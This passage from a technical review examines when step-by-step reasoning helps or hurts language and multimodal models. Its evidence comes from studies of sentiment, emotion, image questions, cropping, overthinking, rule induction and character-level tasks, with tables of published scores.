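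In the second, counterfactual test, the researchers reversed the sentiments in the worked examples, so that praise carried a negative label, and left the question unchanged. For Gemma 2 27B on explicit laptop reviews, agreement with its original predictions was 0.81 with four reversed examples and 0.69 with twelve. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models rely on information in the examples. The falling agreement supports this, but most predictions stayed the same even with twelve reversed examples, so the model evidently still relied heavily on what it learned in training.

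### Financial news

Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers on the Financial PhraseBank, a set of 4,845 sentences from news articles. Five to eight people with knowledge of finance labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative according to its likely short-term effect on the share price. About 59% of the sentences are neutral.

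The models answered in four ways: directly, after short steps, after long steps, or with the label first and an explanation second. The macro-F1 scores, sorted by the share of annotators who agreed on the label, were:

| Model and method | 50–65% agreed | 66–74% | 75–99% | All agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 56.1 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o, short steps | 54.8 | 63.9 | 70.6 | 84.1 |
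| GPT-4o, long steps | 50.5 | 65.0 | 71.8 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o, label first | 56.0 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 55.2 | 65.8 | 73.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1, short steps | 50.4 | 59.1 | 63.5 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1, long steps | 53.4 | 59.4 | 65.0 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4.1, label first | 53.7 | 63.0 | 67.9 | 83.0 |

Writing out steps before the label lowered both models' scores in every column. The reasoning model o3-mini, asked for the label alone, scored 79.7 on the sentences with full agreement, almost the same as GPT-4.1's score with long steps.

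The label-first rows show that the steps cause only part of the loss. An explanation that follows the label cannot change it, yet GPT-4.1 still lost 6 points on the sentences with full agreement, compared with 9 for long steps and 11 for short ones. Over half of the loss therefore came with the request to explain alone. That request may lead the model to look for something to explain, and so to find sentiment in a neutral sentence. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1 called neutral sentences positive in 14% of all cases when it answered directly and in 21% after short steps.

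Vamvourellis and Mehta also found that longer responses scored lower. With long steps, GPT-4.1 scored 82.0 on the shortest fifth of its responses and 49.0 on the longest fifth. They take this as a sign of overthinking, but models also tend to write more about difficult sentences, so difficulty could explain both the length and the errors.

Some answers counted as errors are defensible. Annotators generally marked even a 1% rise in sales as positive. Models that reasoned at length sometimes called such a rise neutral or negative because it was too small to matter, reasoning that Vamvourellis and Mehta describe as economically sound. The labels record quick impressions, so a model that reasons at length can give a different answer without being wrong about the company.

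The data also include sentences where individual words are misleading, such as those reporting a "smaller loss". FinBERT, a small model trained for financial text, consistently got these wrong. All the large models got them right, even when answering directly, so they do not need to write out a simple inference like this.

### Reasoning models and finer labels

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, tested built-in reasoning on film reviews with two labels (IMDB), product reviews with five (Amazon) and Reddit comments with 27 emotions (GoEmotions). Seven of their models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, could switch reasoning on and off. The average gains in F1 from switching it on were:

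| Test | Labels | Gain without examples | Gain with the best number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Amazon | 5 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| GoEmotions | 27 | +4.3 | +3.4 |

Only the emotion test showed a clear gain, and it varied across models. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, rose from 22.0 to 38.0, while the smallest model lost 6.1 points. When prompts on that test included no examples, responses took 5 to 26 times as long with reasoning as without it.

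Huang and Wang attribute the pattern to the number of labels. Telling disappointment from sadness requires weighing small cues, whereas a model that reasons about a clearly favourable film review may focus on a weak subplot and occasionally change its answer. The three tests also differ in subject and style, so the number of labels may not be the only cause.

Their most striking figure, a loss of 19.9 points on IMDB, comes from a single pair of models. Without examples, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 scored 97.9. With examples, both scored 99.3. DeepSeek-R1 can therefore classify the reviews accurately, and its low score without examples probably reflects a misunderstanding of the task or the reply format.

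*PerSo* (2026), a test built on persuasive conversations, shows a similar pattern for emotions. Switching on reasoning raised accuracy on emotions from 35.8% to 41.3% for the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, and from 41.0% to 48.8% for the 397-billion-parameter version. However, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy on the speaker's intent from 73.8% to 66.5%. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps where the cues are implicit.

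Prompted steps did less. Zhang and Yu (2026), in *Emo-Jev*, compared label-only prompts with chain-of-thought prompts on five recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Steps raised macro-F1 in 17 of 40 comparisons and lowered it in 23, and the average slipped from 63.6 to 62.9. Averaged over the five models, the results outside humour detection were:

| Task | Test | Direct answer | With steps | Gain |
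|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 5 labels | SST-5 | 52.2 | 50.5 | −1.7 |
| Sentiment, 3 labels | TweetEval | 69.8 | 68.7 | −1.1 |
| Emotion, 11 labels | SemEval-2018 E-c | 49.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Emotion, 7 labels, Chinese | CMMA | 22.1 | 21.3 | −0.7 |
| Sarcasm | SemEval-2018 3A | 83.6 | 83.2 | −0.4 |
| Sarcasm | iSarcasmEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | +0.8 |

Sarcasm resembles implicit sentiment, since the reader has to notice that the writer doesn't mean the words literally. Reasoning steps helped in 7 of the 10 sarcasm comparisons but in 2 of the 10 on plain sentiment. The average gains on sarcasm are close to zero because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which did worse with steps on every test, lost about 5 points on each sarcasm test. The label-only prompt is a requested baseline, so it may hide part of any gain.

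### When people disagree about the label

Scoring against human labels treats each text as having one right label, which is fair for polarity. *CEI* (2026), a test of indirect speech, puts typical agreement between annotators on sentiment at a kappa above 0.70. Its own annotators reached only 0.21 on emotions, although those who chose different emotions often agreed that the feeling was negative. For GoEmotions, where reasoning helped most, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.27.

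Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, measured how often people agree on emotion labels. Four people relabelled 200 lines of dialogue from each of four widely used tests, and the researchers counted the original label as a fifth opinion. At least four of the five labels matched on only 35% of the lines, most of them neutral. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.14 to 0.43.

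The researchers then counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of the five labels. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 97%, far above the scores against the original labels. The looser rule inflates the scores, because five people who disagree can cover most of the six or seven possible emotions. Still, many answers that the original tests marked wrong matched a label that a person had given.

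Scoring against the majority label limits what a gain can show. Suppose three annotators read a comment as anger and two as disappointment. A model that switches from anger to disappointment after writing out its reasoning loses a point, and one that switches the other way gains one, though annotators support both readings. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) adds that such splits are often systematic, since emotions overlap and some annotators apply labels more broadly than others. A gain of a few points on GoEmotions could therefore mean that the model came closer to the majority's labelling habits.

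However, annotator disagreement does not explain the losses on financial news. Short steps lowered GPT-4.1's score by 5 points where annotators were most divided and by 11 where they all agreed, so the steps did the most harm where the labels were most reliable.

Models can also be asked to predict how annotators will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models estimate the share of annotators who would find, for example, a positive emotion in a comment. On comments that split the annotators, ordinary chat models missed the true share by an average of 29 points when they answered directly and 24 after writing out reasoning steps. Reasoning models missed it by 26. With five worked examples in the prompt, the chat models missed by about 23 points with or without steps, and the reasoning models still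 missed by 26.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's response considered how people from different backgrounds might react. They suspect that training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one correct answer, leads a model to treat this task as if it had one too.

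## Questions about images and diagrams

In every task so far, the model's whole input was text. When a question includes an image, the model can answer wrongly because it misreads the image or because it reasons badly. Suppose a diagram shows two bar magnets and the question is whether they attract or repel each other. The model has to identify which poles face each other and then apply the rule that unlike poles attract. If it misreads one pole, it will reach the wrong answer even if its reasoning is sound.

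Most multimodal models use a *vision encoder*, a network that converts the picture into numerical vectors for the language model to process alongside the words. The reasoning steps they write are usually only text. Each step draws on the picture and all the text before it, so an early mistake about the picture can carry through the rest of the reasoning. Sprague and colleagues left these models out of their comparison, so the evidence on them comes from separate studies.

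### Science questions with explanations

*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, a set of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from elementary and high school science lessons. About half have an image, usually a diagram. Most questions come with a background lecture and an explanation of the answer.

The language models in the study could not take images, so a captioning program described each image in words. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 73.97% when the examples showed only answers and 75.17% when they also showed the lecture and explanation. Lu and colleagues call this chain-of-thought prompting, but the explanation came after the answer, so the 1.2-point gain is not evidence about whether writing out the steps before the answer helps.

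They also tried other orders on 1,000 of the test questions:

| Order of GPT-3's reply | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer, lecture, explanation | 73.6 |
| Lecture, answer | 60.6 |
| Explanation, answer | 56.0 |
| Lecture, explanation, answer | 55.4 |
| Explanation, lecture, answer | 51.5 |

Lu and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to replies that stopped early or ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. If they are right, the results in the table reflect the length limit more than reasoning.

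GPT-3 scored 94.13% when the prompt contained the lecture and explanation that came with the question. Good explanations help, but some of them come close to stating the answer. The explanation for one magnet question, for example, ends by saying that the magnets will attract each other.

### Multimodal-CoT

In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for another cause of the loss. Their method, Multimodal-CoT, fine-tunes models with fewer than a billion parameters on ScienceQA's questions and rationales instead of prompting them.

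In the first experiment, a text-only model of about 200 million parameters scored 81.63% when trained to answer directly and 69.32% when trained to write the rationale first. Running out of tokens did not cause the drop, because the outputs were always shorter than 400 tokens and the limit was 512.

They then split the task into two stages. One model writes a rationale from the question, its context and the options. A second model, trained separately, reads the same text plus the rationale and gives the answer. This version had no access to the image and scored 78.57%. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, 56% of the rationales contained a *hallucination*, an invented detail. For one question about magnets, the model wrote that two south poles faced each other, although the diagram showed a north pole facing a south pole.

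Adding captions raised accuracy only to 79.37%. Giving both stages the image itself worked better. A vision encoder splits the image into patches and produces a vector for each, and the model finds the patches most relevant to each word. It then combines the two sources as

fused = (1 − λ) × text + λ × matching patches,

where the model computes λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image to mix in. Accuracy rose to 85.31%, and the image features corrected 60.7% of the hallucination errors in the sample.

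Hallucinated rationales explain only part of the 12-point fall. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that gave its answer before its rationale, so the rationale could not mislead the answer, and it scored 69.68%, almost as low. Generating the rationale and the answer in separate stages recovered about nine of the twelve points without any image input. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from training such a small model to produce both in one output.

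The fairest way to measure the gain from a rationale is to give the model the image both with and without one. With image features, the small model scored 82.62% when it answered directly and 2.7 points more when it wrote a rationale first. Image features added only one point to its score for direct answers, but almost seven to its score for answers in two stages, with the rationale first. A larger version with 738 million parameters scored 84.56% without the two stages and 90.45% with them, above the human average of 88.40%.

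### Describing the scene first

Compositional Chain-of-Thought, from Mitra, Huang and colleagues' *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), uses prompts alone. It is designed for models that treat a picture as a "bag of objects". Such a model may recognise a laptop, some books and a table but not that the books are on top of the laptop.

The method uses two prompts. In the first, the model is given the picture and the question, and writes a *scene graph*, which lists the relevant objects, their attributes and the relations between them in a fixed format. In the second, it is given the picture, the scene graph and the question, and writes the answer. The model still has the picture when it answers, so it does not have to rely on the scene graph alone.

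The clearest test is Winoground, where each item has two pictures and two captions that use similar words with the roles swapped. For one item, the model LLaVA-1.5 chose "The watering can is larger than the pot" for both pictures, but with scene graphs it matched each picture to the right caption. It still failed on a pair of wrestling pictures, choosing the caption in which the masked wrestler hits the unmasked one for both.

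The table compares the method with a prompt that has no steps and with "Let's think step by step". SEED-Bench is a broader multiple-choice test of image understanding. The Winoground score is the share of items for which the model matched everything correctly. All scores are percentages.

| Model | SEED-Bench, no steps | "Let's think" | Scene graph | Winoground, no steps | "Let's think" | Scene graph |
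|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 13B | 48.2 | 37.6 | 56.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.2 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| Sphinx | 71.6 | 70.3 | 74.2 | 16.3 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4V | 69.1 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 41.0 | 43.3 |

On SEED-Bench, "Let's think step by step" lowered the scores of the three open models, while the scene graph raised them. On Winoground, both prompts raised every model's score, and the scene graph raised it by 1.0 to 5.5 points more than "Let's think step by step" did. GPT-4V gained 7.5 points there with "Let's think step by step" and 9.8 with the scene graph.

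Mitra and colleagues also replaced the scene graph with an ordinary caption. On seven SEED-Bench categories, LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.9% with no intermediate step, 70.7% with a caption and 72.1% with a scene graph. Asking the model to add coordinates for every object lowered the score to 70.5%. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA gained nothing from scene graphs. Mitra and colleagues expect little benefit on tasks that depend more on language than on vision, such as understanding documents.

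In later work, *SceneAlign* (2026) uses scene graphs to generate good and bad examples of step-by-step reasoning, then trains five multimodal models on these examples.

### Cropping and zooming

A scene graph still turns the picture into text. In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), they can crop, zoom in on or rotate a picture, then continue reasoning with the edited picture. This lets them read a sign that is tiny in the original photograph or a page photographed upside down.

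The approach reached 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in high-resolution images. OpenAI compared the new models with earlier ones that were also trained differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of zooming. According to the announcement, the models sometimes made unnecessary edits, misread a picture after cropping it correctly, or gave different answers on different attempts. OpenAI has since deprecated both models.

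Image editing has since become common. In *AgentVista* (2026), cropping was the most frequent image operation that models performed by running code. The GPT-5 series relied most on code, while the Gemini and Claude series used web search more often.

Some reported gains are large. *InSight-o3* (2025) adds a second model that searches the picture for whatever the main model specifies. This raised GPT-5-mini's score from 39.0% to 61.5% on O3-Bench, where a question may require combining information from several parts of a map or several charts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 80.1% to 87.6% on V*.

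However, the benefit may not come from the returned crop. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, to request crops. During both training and testing, one version received each cropped image, while the other received only a line of text saying that the image output had been skipped. Both still had to write what they were looking for and the coordinates of the region.

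The results below include the same model before this training. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the average over six tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* | HR-Bench-8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 80.6 | 68.6 | 73.9 |
| Untrained, with tools | 62.8 | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| Trained, receives the crops | 78.5 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
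| Trained, receives only the text line | 78.0 | 67.5 | 71.2 |

The version that received no crops did slightly better on average than the version that did, and it answered 29% to 46% faster. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part is the text the model writes when it requests a crop, because this text already specifies where to look and what to find.

The first row of the table weakens that conclusion. The untrained model, answering directly, did better than either trained version, so neither the crops nor the text around them produced a gain on these tests. The crops may be redundant because the model can already see enough in the original picture. Shao and colleagues limit their claim to current tests and leave open whether harder ones would make the crops necessary. O3-Bench may be such a test, although *InSight-o3* adds a second model as well as changing the crops.

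Earlier studies support the same conclusion. In one, replacing the crops with noise lowered accuracy on V* by 0.52 points, or one question out of 191, while corrupting the text lowered it by 13 points. In another, only 57% of the crops contained the object the model was looking for. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) still argues that explicit zooming can be useful, because it shows a reader which region an answer rests on. This helps only if the model used that region.

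### Tests that separate seeing from reasoning

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, compared chain-of-thought with direct answers on six perception tasks and six reasoning tasks. They used 14 models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2025 or earlier. The direct answers are a requested baseline. These were the clearest average gains:

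| Task | Kind | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Perception | −4.8 |
| Marking where a described object is | Perception | −4.6 |
| Using general knowledge about what a picture shows | Perception | −3.3 |
| Science questions | Reasoning | +2.9 |
| Comparing several images | Reasoning | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | Reasoning | +6.1 |

As in text-only problems, chain-of-thought prompting seems to improve mathematics answers by helping with the calculation. One diagram shows four angles on a straight line, measuring x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2 degrees. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose 168 for x when it answered directly. When it wrote out its steps, it set the sum of the angles equal to 180, simplified this to 15x/12 = 180 and found the correct answer, 144.

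However, writing out reasoning does not make the objects in an image easier to see. When asked how many items were in a picture of nine, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven of them one by one and answered 7. A list cannot include an object that the model has missed. Matching faces depends even more on perception, because little of what distinguishes two faces is easy to put into words.

On visual puzzles about logic or algorithms, writing out reasoning steps tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones, though it could hurt large models too. For example, GPT-4o gave the correct missing number in a hexagon puzzle when it answered directly. When it wrote out steps, it tried several sums and averages, found no consistent pattern and gave a wrong number.

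Jin and colleagues had o4-mini break these problems into smaller questions to see which part was harder. Some questions, such as spotting a visual pattern, required looking at the picture, while others, such as solving an equation, could be answered from text alone. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions. Their scores on those questions also predicted how they did on the full problems better than their text-only scores did.

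To answer questions about charts, a model has to read values and often calculate with them. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), writing out steps lowered accuracy on ChartQA from 83.4% to 79.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 86.3% to 82.3% for the 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. Both models also did worse with steps on two other visual tests.

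More recent models see much better, but they still make both kinds of mistake. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,391 puzzles like those in IQ tests, such as finding the odd one out or completing a sequence. The three newest models, all from 2026, were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They averaged between 41.3% and 70.9% on abstract shapes, compared with 26.8% for the other models, and at most 78.2% on puzzles with real-world objects. All three scored below humans.

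For 209 of the puzzles, five of the models had to describe the picture before solving it. A judge model compared each description with one that people had checked. This splits the accuracy into two parts:

P(right answer) = P(good description) × P(right answer | good description) + P(bad description) × P(right answer | bad description).

Even after a good description, the strongest models gave the wrong answer on about 9% to 12% of puzzles. Those errors probably come from reasoning, although a description can pass the judge and still omit an important detail. A reasoning model may also have worked on the puzzle before writing its description, so its answer may not depend on the description.

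Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then gave models the checked descriptions, which state what is in the picture but not the rule. In a separate experiment, they let o3 crop and process the images with code. Both changes raised accuracy but left some errors. The study gives no figure for any gain over direct answers on the description task, because every response there began with a description.

### Losing track of the image

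Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to check the picture, but it may not use them. Jin and colleagues divided rationales into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model reconsidered what it saw and where it reconsidered its argument. The model reconsidered its argument most often around the middle, but reconsidered the picture less and less from start to finish.

This pattern alone does not show that the models forgot the picture, since a student solving a geometry problem also looks hardest at the diagram at first and then calculates. The team found further evidence in the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. As Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking reasoned, it gave more weight to its own text and less to the image. Some of that shift is expected, because the text keeps growing and the image does not.

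In another, more telling experiment, they covered essential parts of the pictures with mosaics so that the questions could not be answered. The models expressed more doubt about the pictures but still seldom declined to answer.

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) also identifies declining perception as a major bottleneck. It compares the answers that Vision-R1, a multimodal reasoning model, gives without reasoning, partway through its reasoning and after full reasoning.

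### Reasoning past a correct answer

A model may also reach the right answer and then abandon it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this *harmful overthinking*. They call it *verbose overthinking* when the model keeps reasoning but does not change its right answer, since this only wastes time.

To find the moment when the right answer first becomes available, they cut each rationale at every line break. After each cut they added a sentence announcing that the model had suddenly found the answer, followed by the start of an answer box. The model then had to commit itself. Cutting before the first step gives a forced baseline. The accuracy of one of the five models, MM-Eureka, was as follows, in percent:

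| Test | Direct answer | Full reasoning | Gain | Stopped at first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 82.1 | 82.8 | +0.7 | 87.8 |
| VMCBench (general picture questions) | 75.8 | 76.4 | +0.6 | 86.0 |
| MMStar (general picture questions) | 60.3 | 64.0 | +3.7 | 71.6 |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 67.9 | 72.8 | +4.9 | 82.4 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 38.6 | 48.2 | +9.6 | 59.5 |

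The gains from full reasoning are largest in mathematics and close to zero on diagrams and one of the general tests, which is similar to the comparison by Jin and colleagues. The last column shows what the model would score if it stopped reasoning at the right moment. The difference between that score and the full-reasoning score is the rate of harmful overthinking, which ranges from 5.0% of questions on AI2D to 11.3% on MathVerse.

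Nobody can stop a model this way in practice, because it requires knowing the answer. The last column may also overstate the model's ability. A model that switches between four options will eventually land on the right one by luck, and the method counts that as a correct answer. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without options (24% against 11%), where lucky guesses are less likely. This answers part of the objection, although questions without options may also be harder in other ways.

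A judge model classified 4,842 of these reversals. Most came from misreading the picture or from faulty logic, and calculation errors were not the largest group for any combination of model and test. In one case, a model correctly counted six bricks, then wrote incorrectly that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to five. In a question about a food web, a model first said correctly that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared. It switched to herring after writing that herring would increase.

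Making the models reason less did not solve the problem, since an answer can stay the same for a few steps and still be wrong. When the team stopped a model as soon as its answer had stayed the same for two consecutive steps, the average rationale shrank from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%.

All five multimodal models were open research models, so the rates may not apply to the leading commercial ones. The problem also occurs with text questions. The reasoning model Qwen3 reached the right answer and then lost it on 22.1% of questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 33.3% of competition mathematics questions from AIME 2025.

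## Pattern learning, face recognition and character-level tasks

Studies of ordinary uses found losses such as lower translation scores and less faithful summaries, but Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for losses deliberately. They adapted for models six psychology tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, and compared direct answers with answers given after written steps. For the direct answers, they asked for the answer alone and cut the reply off after 10 tokens, so their baseline lies between one that only requests a direct answer and one that forces it.

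### Letter strings, faces and vehicles

In *artificial grammar learning*, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow an unstated rule and judges whether a new string follows the same rule. The rule is a small diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. A string is valid if some path along the arrows from start to end spells it. People can often tell which strings fit without being able to say why, and in some experiments they do worse when they try to state the rule.

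In one problem, the examples include DGBDC, FDQMUMR and FDMQUQC, and the new string is DGBDQC. The new string is valid, and each of its five pairs of neighbouring letters (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) occurs in the examples. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it wrote that all the examples had seven letters and rejected DGBDQC for having six, but nine of the 15 examples have fewer than seven.

The face task is based on an experiment in which people watched a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber's face picked the right person out of eight similar faces 38% of the time, compared with 64% for those who did an unrelated task. Psychologists call this effect *verbal overshadowing*. Liu and colleagues explain that people recognise a face by how its parts are arranged but tend to describe the parts one by one. In their version, a model sees one computer-generated face and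 picks the same person from five candidates who all fit the same description of race, gender, age, eyes and hair.

In the third task, the model learns to sort ten vehicles into Class A and Class B, with feedback after each guess. One feature, such as driving on glaciers, predicts the right class for about eight of them. Each vehicle has a unique licence plate, so after one pass through the list a model can look up every answer in the conversation. People who try to explain the classes tend to settle on the rule that works 80% of the time and learn the exceptions more slowly.

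These are the percentage scores on the first two tasks for the four models tested on both. Guessing would give 50% on the grammar task and 20% on the face recognition task.

| Model | Grammar, direct | Grammar, steps | Gain | Faces, direct | Faces, steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | −23.1 | 64.0 | 51.2 | −12.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | −8.0 | 44.0 | 29.6 | −14.4 |
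| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | +1.8 | 97.8 | 94.8 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 61.95 | −6.05 | 66.0 | 54.6 | −11.4 |

Four Llama models also lost between 1.8 and 8.8 points on the grammar task. Two open models did slightly worse on face recognition, but they scored below chance even when answering directly, often replying that all the pictures showed the same person.

The study's best-known figure is a drop of 36.3 points on the grammar task. It compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview (57.7%) with GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) on 440 of the 4,400 problems. GPT-4o scored 62.5% on the same problems when it wrote out its steps, so most of the drop appears within a single model, and o1-preview scored only about five points lower than that.

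On the vehicle task, GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average to get every label right when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote out steps. Writing out steps raised the average from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. With steps, GPT-4o levelled off at about eight correct labels out of ten, the number of vehicles that fit the apparent rule. Steps did help it on the first pass, when every vehicle was new and a general rule was the best available guide.

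### Where people do worse and models mostly do not

The other three tasks gave mixed results. In one, people judge whether two statements can both be true, such as "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". People are worse at noticing the contradiction if they first explain how both might be true. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one of the three sets of statements, and Llama 3.1 70B from 55.6% to 81.6%. Liu and colleagues point out that the people in the original experiment had no training in logic, while the models' training data included a great deal of it. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost about four to eight percentage points on the two larger sets.

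In another task, people judge how much water to put in a glass so that the water reaches the rim at the same tilt as in a second glass. They do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Five multimodal models scored between 35% and 42% when answering directly, and chain-of-thought prompting made no significant difference. The models presumably have no experience of tilting glasses to draw on, so reasoning in steps doesn't replace a better method.

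The last task is choosing the best of four apartments. The original participants saw 48 statements for four seconds each, and those who deliberated afterwards chose worse than those who were distracted. Models can reread every statement, so the task becomes a long addition problem. Chain-of-thought prompting helped in most cases, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81% to 95% on the easiest set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this version may have removed the memory limit that hurts people.

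One test of whether human failures are a good guide to model failures compared the study's 50 differences in performance between direct and step-by-step answers with 378 from Sprague and colleagues. None of 100,000 random samples from the larger set had as large an average loss from answering in steps. The test somewhat exaggerates the evidence because it treats the 50 differences as independent, although they come from only six tasks, and because it includes three large losses by Llama 3.1 70B on the apartment task, where the model often failed to return any answer. Those three account for about two points of the average loss.

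### Finding a rule and applying it

Prompts for coin flips and last letters state the rule or demonstrate it step by step, while in a grammar problem the model has to infer the rule. This seems to explain why the large gains on those two tasks don't carry over to grammar, even though all three are puzzles about symbols.

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of problem more widely, using nine datasets in which the prompt shows pairs of inputs and outputs, such as lists of numbers changed by an unstated function, and the model has to produce the output for a new input. Across 16 models without built-in reasoning, direct answers scored 5.1 points higher than chain-of-thought on average. The gap grew with the number of examples in the prompt, and more elaborate methods of written reasoning did even worse than chain-of-thought.

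They then tested whether the harm came from the length of the rationale or its content. A rationale puts a few hundred tokens between the examples and the answer, which might weaken the model's grasp of the pattern. They had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer, so distance does some harm. But on two of the datasets the filler did less harm than a real rationale. Moving the rationale in front of the examples helped a lot but still left the models less accurate than when they answered directly. Something in the content of the reasoning therefore also lowered accuracy.

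In a further experiment on two datasets, models were better at applying a rule they were given than at stating the rule from examples. On one of them, MiniSCAN, they both stated and applied the rule correctly in only 5.3% of cases but got 16.7% of the answers right with chain-of-thought, so many correct answers followed an incorrect explanation. Zheng and colleagues infer that a model can pick up a pattern without stating it, much as it does when answering directly, and that a wrong explanation interferes with this.

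In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) had models infer hidden rules from records of games. Under one chess rule, for example, a piece moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. On one unusual chess rule, models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

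They describe a model's error after step k as

eₖ = (1 − γα) eₖ₋₁ − γε,

where α is how well the step addresses the real problem, γ is how much weight the model gives its result, and ε is random noise. A relevant step has a positive α and shrinks the previous error. A misleading one, such as GPT-4o's claim about seven-letter strings, has a negative α and enlarges it. The equation is an assumption about how reasoning works, not a measurement.

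The game scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Three of the four reasoning models were small, including two with 32 billion parameters, so size may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o also judged all the answers, including its own.

### Spelling, counting and palindromes

Character-level tasks have simple, stated rules. Their difficulty is that a model reads tokens, not letters. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on six such tasks, using English words and random strings. Qwen3.6-27B took all six with built-in reasoning off and on. With four examples in the prompt, its scores in percent, averaged over the two kinds of text, were:

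| Task | What the model has to give | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting characters | The length of a string | 98.0 | 100.0 | +2.0 |
| Finding a letter | Whether a string contains a given letter | 98.1 | 99.0 | +0.9 |
| Palindromes | Whether a string reads the same in both directions | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |
| Longest string | The longest item in a list | 97.5 | 96.5 | −1.0 |
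| Edit distance | The fewest single-letter changes that turn one string into another | 32.8 | 29.8 | −3.0 |
| Extracting a span | The text between two character positions in a long document | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The loss on palindromes is statistically significant, but it depends on the prompt. Reasoning lowered the score from 89.9% to 81.9% when the prompt included one example, but raised it from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt included none.

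With four examples in the prompt, reasoning reduced accuracy, and all of the loss came from real palindromes. The model recognised 90.8% of them with reasoning off and 77.3% with it on, and it rejected nearly all the other strings either way. Copying mistakes would produce this pattern, because getting one letter wrong when spelling a word backwards makes a real palindrome look like an ordinary word but rarely makes an ordinary word look like a palindrome. Such mistakes would not explain why reasoning helped when the prompt had no examples.

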